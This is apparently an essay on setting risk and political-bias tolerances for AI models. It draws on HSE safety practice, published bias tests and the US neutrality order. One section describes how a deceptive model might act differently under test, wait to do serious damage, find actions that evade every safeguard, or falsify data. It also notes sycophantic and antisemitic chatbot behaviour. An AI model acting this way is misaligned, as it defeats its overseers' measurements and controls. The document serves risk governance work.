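Most developers, including OpenAI, set capability thresholds for their models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should derive these thresholds from limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company would first decide how much a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. It would then map the steps from the model's capabilities to the damage and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Developers could use the same method to set a limit on a failure rate.

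Setting a limit in expected deaths lets a company compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may permit much more risk in one area than in the other. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate.

But the company could lower the estimate instead. To guard against this, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step, so that nobody controls the final figure. Their main doubt is whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, some dangers may be unforeseen, and governments know more about potential attackers while companies know more about the models. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without settling them, and that companies rely mainly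 on capability thresholds for now.

Later work deals more with procedure than with the numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes translating society's tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators, one for the danger and one for how well the safeguards work. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting expected harm into categories and fixing the response to each in advance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each step of an attack without a language model and then with one, using historical rates and expert review. But Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

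Practice has changed less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers mostly still use capability thresholds and often leave out a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance because the policy referred to "severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI's governance framework sets a severity threshold of 50 deaths, which almost matches HSE's threshold for major accidents, but only HSE also sets a maximum frequency.

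Regulators disagree widely about acceptable accident frequencies, so copying one from another industry wouldn't settle what failure rate to permit for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

### Comparison with what the AI replaces

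A company might argue that its system is acceptable if it does no more harm than the person or system it replaces. European transport regulation has a similar principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The company can measure both failure rates with the same test, and if the two systems' failures are equally dangerous, it doesn't have to estimate how often a failure leads to harm.

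The baseline for this comparison can shift. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one or a competitor's while the total risk keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns of a slippery slope, and rejects using every available model as the baseline because some have poor safeguards. The effect is the gradual loss that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated, but across an industry.

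A fixed baseline from before the AI system arrived would stop the slide, but it would still have to reflect how use changes. Suppose a nurses' helpline gives unsafe advice in 1% of a million calls, and a chatbot does so in 0.5% of 10 million conversations. Unsafe answers rise from 10,000 to 50,000, even though the chatbot is safer per answer. Whether people are worse off depends on what they would have done without the extra 9 million conversations. Some would have seen a doctor, but others would have guessed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there may be no baseline for an AI system escaping human control.

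### Costs and benefits

Under HSE's ALARP duty, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and more for risks that people especially dread. Suppose a new safeguard would halve the 36 deaths in the chatbot example at a cost of £20 million a year. That is £1.1 million per death prevented, which is close to HSE's figure, so the company should add the safeguard. If it cost £2 billion a year, or £111 million per death prevented, the company could reasonably refuse.

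Under ALARP, unlike under a fixed margin, an improvement can tighten the limit on later drift. If an update cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1% at little cost, the company has shown that 1% is practicable. It would then need a good reason to let the rate return to 2%, even if 2% was within the original tolerance. HSE also expects standards of good practice to rise as technology improves.

A calculation of this kind can justify almost any risk to a few people if enough others benefit. HSE therefore applies the upper limit first and weighs costs only below it, so that no one has to bear an extreme risk for everyone else's convenience. This addresses the unfairness, but the estimates are still uncertain. With the 14-fold uncertainty in the chatbot example, the £1.1 million could be £80,000 or £15 million. Many benefits are also hard to price. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators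 used company revenue to estimate an industry's benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery made with AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes counting such downstream benefits when engineers consider using complex models in safety-critical work. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also adds another uncertain estimate that a company could set too high.

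The calculation fails if the possible harm is unlimited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and offers ALARP as a solution. But if the severity is infinite, no precaution is disproportionately expensive, so someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or cap its probability directly. HSE's individual limits are unsuitable for setting that cap. A 1 in 1 million annual chance of killing everyone would count as broadly acceptable because each person's risk is only 1 in 1 million, yet the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths a year.

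### Consent

People may accept a much higher risk when they choose it. According to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), NASA's limit for a crewed space mission is a 1 in 270 chance of death. HSE likewise tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who are paid, as for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. On this view, a chatbot for adults who know its failure rate could be allowed a higher failure rate than one a school gives to children.

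Few users are in that position. Most don't know how often a chatbot fails, and a user who accepted one version hasn't agreed to the next. The victim of a cyberattack planned with AI may never have used the AI. Better information and a choice of versions would help users but not the victim.

For risks of this sort, HSE relies on political consent. In its 1988 document, it held that final judgments belong to the people who bear the risk, and that society should settle them through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits for AI. Political consent is better than having users tick a box, but a parliament can consent only for its own country, and a chatbot's failures can harm people anywhere. Consent is therefore most useful for deciding who should get extra protection. It can't determine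 the permitted failure rate unless people also have some estimate of the harm.

### Failures that happen together

The formula gives an average, which can hide very different risks. Suppose one chatbot fails 10,000 times every day, while another fails 10 million times on one day in 1,000 and never on the others. Their average failure rates are the same. Under the earlier assumptions, the first causes a death about every ten days, while the second causes 100 deaths in a single day about once every three years. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. HSE wrote that limit for industrial sites and warned against applying it directly to other hazards, but the example still shows why an average failure rate isn't enough. A test of the second chatbot would also find no failures on 999 days out of 1,000.

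AI systems are prone to clusters of failures because millions of conversations may depend on the same weights and system prompt. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users reached people everywhere within days. A company can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

Safeguards can fail together. If three independent safeguards each miss 1 failure in 100, all three miss 1 in a million. But if they share a flaw that disables them all in 1 case in 1,000, they all miss at least 1 failure in 1,000. A second AI model that monitors the first may share its blind spots, particularly if both learned from similar data.

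### Deception and sabotage

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and include it in their calculations, but they found deliberate acts harder to include. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and suspended the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run a test. HSE concluded that it couldn't predict how often such errors would happen, but it could judge which defences made them less likely. It estimated that human factors and similar influences would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold.

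That estimate relied on three features of British reactors: they shut down automatically, their dangerous faults usually develop slowly, and competent managers would notice a determined attempt to defeat the protection. An AI agent, by contrast, may act in seconds, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than its predecessor's.

A model that deceives on purpose also makes each part of the formula unreliable. It may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make its measured failure rate too low. It may wait for an opportunity to do serious damage, so the average severity of its past failures would underestimate the harm from future ones. It may also look for an action that all the safeguards miss, in which case multiplying their separate miss rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail together. The 0.17% rate of data falsification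 that Apollo Research measured in GPT-6 Astra is useful evidence of what the model can do, but entering it in the formula would treat a choice that depends on circumstances as a random fault.

For these failures, a company can limit the damage a model can do. It might let an agent spend up to £1,000 without human approval. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because 10,000 copies that each spend £1,000 on the same day would cost £10 million. The company could also suspend the agent and investigate after one confirmed case of sabotage, however low the average failure rate. HSE allows for such caution, advising that when uncertainty is great, a decision may need to depend more on the possible consequences than on their likelihood.

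## Political balance: a tolerance around a disputed target

Nearly everyone agrees that deaths should be rare, so the Health and Safety Executive mainly had to decide how rare. Setting a threshold for political neutrality is harder, because people disagree about the target as well as the permitted distance from it. If someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one reader may think a neutral answer gives both sides equal space, while another thinks it follows the evidence, even if that favours one party. A third may want the chatbot to decline to answer. A company can measure how far its model is from any of these ideals, but it can't use that measurement to choose between them.

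### Two companies' tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias five weeks apart in autumn 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model scores replies from 0 (best) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reports worst scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

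OpenAI also ran the judge on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias. Most of those replies were not about politics. If one reply in 100 was political, up to 1% of the political replies could have been biased. A limit should therefore apply to the rate among political conversations only.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair covering one topic from opposite political sides. The prompts include questions and requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

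Anthropic has since reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 test without giving new scores.

The GPT-5 models were the least biased of the four that OpenAI tested, but GPT-5 came fifth of six in Anthropic's test. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic ran GPT-5 without a system prompt but gave Claude one that told it to be even-handed. The tests also measure different things. A chatbot that gives an angry liberal and an angry conservative equally long and enthusiastic replies agreeing with them could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it treats both sides alike, and badly on OpenAI's, because it amplifies both users' views. If a chatbot answered questions calmly and fairly but wrote much better essays for one party than for the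 other, OpenAI's questions would probably not reveal the bias, but Anthropic's paired prompts are designed to detect it.

Both companies rely on judge models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two judge models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

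Two judges can also agree because they share a bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify news articles by political slant. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a judge's error rates differ this much between the two sides, it would score a rightward shift in a model's replies differently from an equal leftward shift.

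### What users think of the same answers

A company could let users decide what counts as slanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall took this approach in a study that put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans compared the anonymised answers in pairs (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025), making 180,126 evaluations in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

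On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises unbiased output, had the second-strongest perceived slant.

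Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the size of the slant than about its direction. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers seemed less slanted, especially to Republicans, and users trusted them more. This suggests that many companies could have moved their models somewhat to the right before Democrats objected.

However, users can be wrong about facts. Hall points out that an answer may seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa. Most of the study's questions involved trade-offs between values, so it provides little evidence of how users would rate a factual statement about, for example, vaccine safety.

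### How the test conditions change the result

In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from this study to six newer models. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter marked whether the answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

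OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context. A critic then repeated the experiment, removing one condition after another, and published the results as *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The first row shows the Post's figures, which the critic roughly reproduced.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
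|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Under a 20% limit, GPT-5.5 would fail in the first three rows and pass in the last. But presenting both sides is a low standard, since a model can do so and still recommend the same party's policy every time. The critic therefore had other models rescore the answers in the last row. They found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's, although Claude's answers always gave the right-leaning arguments serious consideration.

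The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. That made it more balanced under the Post's scoring, but many people would prefer a chatbot that didn't offer such an argument.

The critic kept only the questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a sensible way to identify current disputes, but it means the target changes with public opinion. If a party adopts a position it used to reject, a question can enter the test, and a model that still gives its old answer will appear to have moved towards the other party. The critic cites birthright citizenship and the annexation of Greenland as examples of such shifts among Republicans. Rescoring stored answers,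 as the appliance shop could do after its manual changed, would show how much of the apparent drift came from the change in politics.

Results vary with the definition used. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The four included ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had estimated a bias rate below 0.01%.

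### The US order on neutral AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires models to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

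The order's one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Readers will disagree about whether the order introduces a slant or removes one, depending on whether they regard systemic racism as a well-supported finding or as ideology. According to Schaul, Democrats feared that the order would tilt AI to the right.

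In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and the order then requires it to pay for removing the system.

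The memo therefore specifies a behaviour and an action, but not a metric, a reference version, a numerical threshold or a time window. Two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions while both following the memo. The order avoids detailed rules so that vendors can take different approaches. It also lets them meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so a company might defend a deliberate slant by publishing it. An accidental slant would not break the rule on intentional judgments, but it could still breach the broader neutrality requirement.

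In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring changes to existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation and other civil society groups had told OMB that Grok's conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points violated the order. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok.

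Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, issued drafts of an AI contract clause in March and June 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the revised draft, partly over the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause around the end of September (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). In October, the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

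### Grok and the difference between drift and revision

xAI's chatbot Grok changed direction several times in 2025, and the changes had different causes. In May, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began to publish the prompts. In July, the company itself added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the instruction days later, after Grok's antisemitic posts.

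A company can always say afterwards that it intended a change, and a tolerance means nothing if that excuse is accepted. A change should count as a revision of the target only if someone with authority over the target announced it beforehand and said what would be different, and any other departure should count as drift. By this rule, the South Africa replies were drift, because xAI said nobody had approved them. The published instruction to be less politically correct revised the target, and the antisemitic posts were drift from the revised target.

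A later case is less clear. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers. On transgender rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on certain topics. If xAI intended the change and didn't announce it, outsiders should treat it as drift. They would need to test topics separately to notice it.

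Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok's answers had shifted along with politics in Washington. Brookings acknowledges that such quizzes are a crude measure.

An announced revision can still be bad, and people who relied on the old behaviour may object, as GPT-4o's users did. But xAI could reasonably have argued that some movement to the right was a correction, because both parties had rated its models as left-leaning that spring. Announcing a revision lets people debate the new target and lets testers measure later versions against it.

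### When two groups can accept the same model

Suppose a test scores a model's slant as the percentage of its answers that favour the left minus the percentage that favour the right. Group A thinks a model should follow expert opinion, which on some disputed questions is closer to the left, so its ideal score is 20. Group B thinks a model should favour each side equally often, so its ideal is 0. Each group also tolerates some distance from its ideal.

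If the ideals are a and b and the tolerances are s and t, the groups accept the ranges from a − s to a + s and from b − t to b + t. These ranges overlap only if

|a − b| ≤ s + t

In words, the gap between the ideals must be no larger than the sum of the tolerances.

| | Group A accepts | Group B accepts | Gap between ideals | Sum of tolerances | Scores both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerates 15 points, B tolerates 10 | 5 to 35 | −10 to 10 | 20 | 25 | 5 to 10 |
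| A tolerates 8 points, B tolerates 10 | 12 to 28 | −10 to 10 | 20 | 18 | none |

In the second row, no model can satisfy both groups. A score of 11 comes close, but it falls 1 point outside each group's range. Better training or measurement can't help, because satisfying both groups would require them to change their ideals or their tolerances.

Even in the first row, the shared range is narrow. If the approved version scores 9, an ordinary relative limit of 5 points would allow an update to score 14, which group B rejects. The permitted drift depends on how close the approved version's score is to the edge of the shared range.

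The test also has to be precise enough to show that a score lies within a range only 5 points wide. Suppose 36% of answers lean one way or the other and the true score is 7.5, the middle of the range. The company would need about 6,000 independent answers for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval fits inside the range. The Post used 30 questions and OpenAI about 500.

When more than two groups are compared on a single scale, checking every pair is enough, because if each pair has a shared range, all the groups share one. With two scales, such as economic and social slant, every pair can overlap without all the groups overlapping. Suppose three groups have ideals at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10 points, and each accepts anything within 5.5 points of its ideal. Each pair can agree on the midpoint between their ideals, which is 5 points from both. But the center of the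 triangle is 5.8 points from each ideal, and any other point is farther than that from at least one, so no position is acceptable to all three. Sakhawat and colleagues argue that a single political scale is too crude for auditing models, and adding scales can reveal that an apparent compromise doesn't exist.

### Limits that don't require an agreed ideal

One option is to limit only behaviour that nearly everyone condemns, such as praising Hitler, inventing quotations from politicians, or refusing to write a joke about one party's leader after writing one about the other's. A regulator could define this as behaviour that at least 70% of each party's supporters find unacceptable. The limit could be strict because so few people would defend what it forbids, and a test for antisemitism before Grok's July update might have stopped the posts. A government could adopt the limit now, without first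 settling the wider dispute over political balance. However, GPT-5.5 could consistently recommend left-leaning policies without breaching it, and many Republicans would regard that as the main problem.

Another option is to limit how fast a model's slant can change, without saying where it should end up. Under a cap of 3 points a quarter, for example, a sudden shift like Grok's would trigger a review whichever direction it took. But the cap also protects whatever slant the model starts with. A model with a score of 30 would need seven quarters to come within group B's range, and group B could fairly object to the wait. The cap would also allow a steady shift of 12 points a year unless the company kept a fixed reference as well. To let a slanted model improve sooner, the company could allow faster changes if it announces them in advance and surveys show that both parties prefer the result.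 Even then, the cap mainly gives people time to notice a change and object.

Setting a separate limit for each affected group would prevent a company from using an average to conceal dissatisfaction. If conservatives rate a model 20 points too far left and liberals rate it 20 points too far right, the average error is zero even though both groups consider the model biased. The company could require that neither group rate the model more than 10 points off on average, or that refusal rates for matched left-wing and right-wing requests differ by no more than 2 percentage points. But someone has to choose the groups, and people who know that their ratings determine the limit have a reason to exaggerate. If no range of behavior is acceptable to every group, a single model can't meet all the limits.

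Once the company knows that, it can stop looking for one setting that suits everyone and consider offering several versions. Sam Altman said in 2023 that users should be able to personalise ChatGPT because "neutral" means different things to different people. Hall thinks a choice of models would make people feel less coerced, but worries that each would tell its users only what they already believe. Separate versions also don't work for a government benefits assistant, which ought to give every applicant the same answer.

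The remaining option is to agree on a procedure. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, technology executives currently decide the political direction of their models because they lack better tools. The public could have a say instead, much as HSE looks to political consent for decisions about risk. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then selected rules that had support across groups with different opinions. Hall suggests that companies could periodically survey small groups of users, since surveys of 10,000 people are too expensive to run often, and adjust their models as political norms change.

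However, selecting rules with broad support tends to leave out the disputed ones, and people who agree on a rule may disagree about what it requires. Written specifications already contain such conflicts. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse to write rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views, but it also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and its test penalizes refusals to write persuasive essays. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its specification did not get a perfect score from the judge.

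*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale. The researchers wrote scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. They found that strong divergence was a good sign of a contradiction or gap in the specification. Where a specification has such a flaw, a model's behaviour could change between versions without clearly breaching the written target, so there would be no definite standard for applying a tolerance.

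A procedure can deal with these conflicts if it covers cases as well as principles. The company could look for questions on which models diverge, ask a panel drawn from both parties to choose between actual answers, and publish the choices as precedents. The panel would also have to rank the principles. Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh users' perceptions of slant. A panel might decide, for example, that the chatbot should state the evidence on vaccines plainly even if one party's supporters rate the answer as biased. Those supporters would still know who made the decision and how to ask for a new one.
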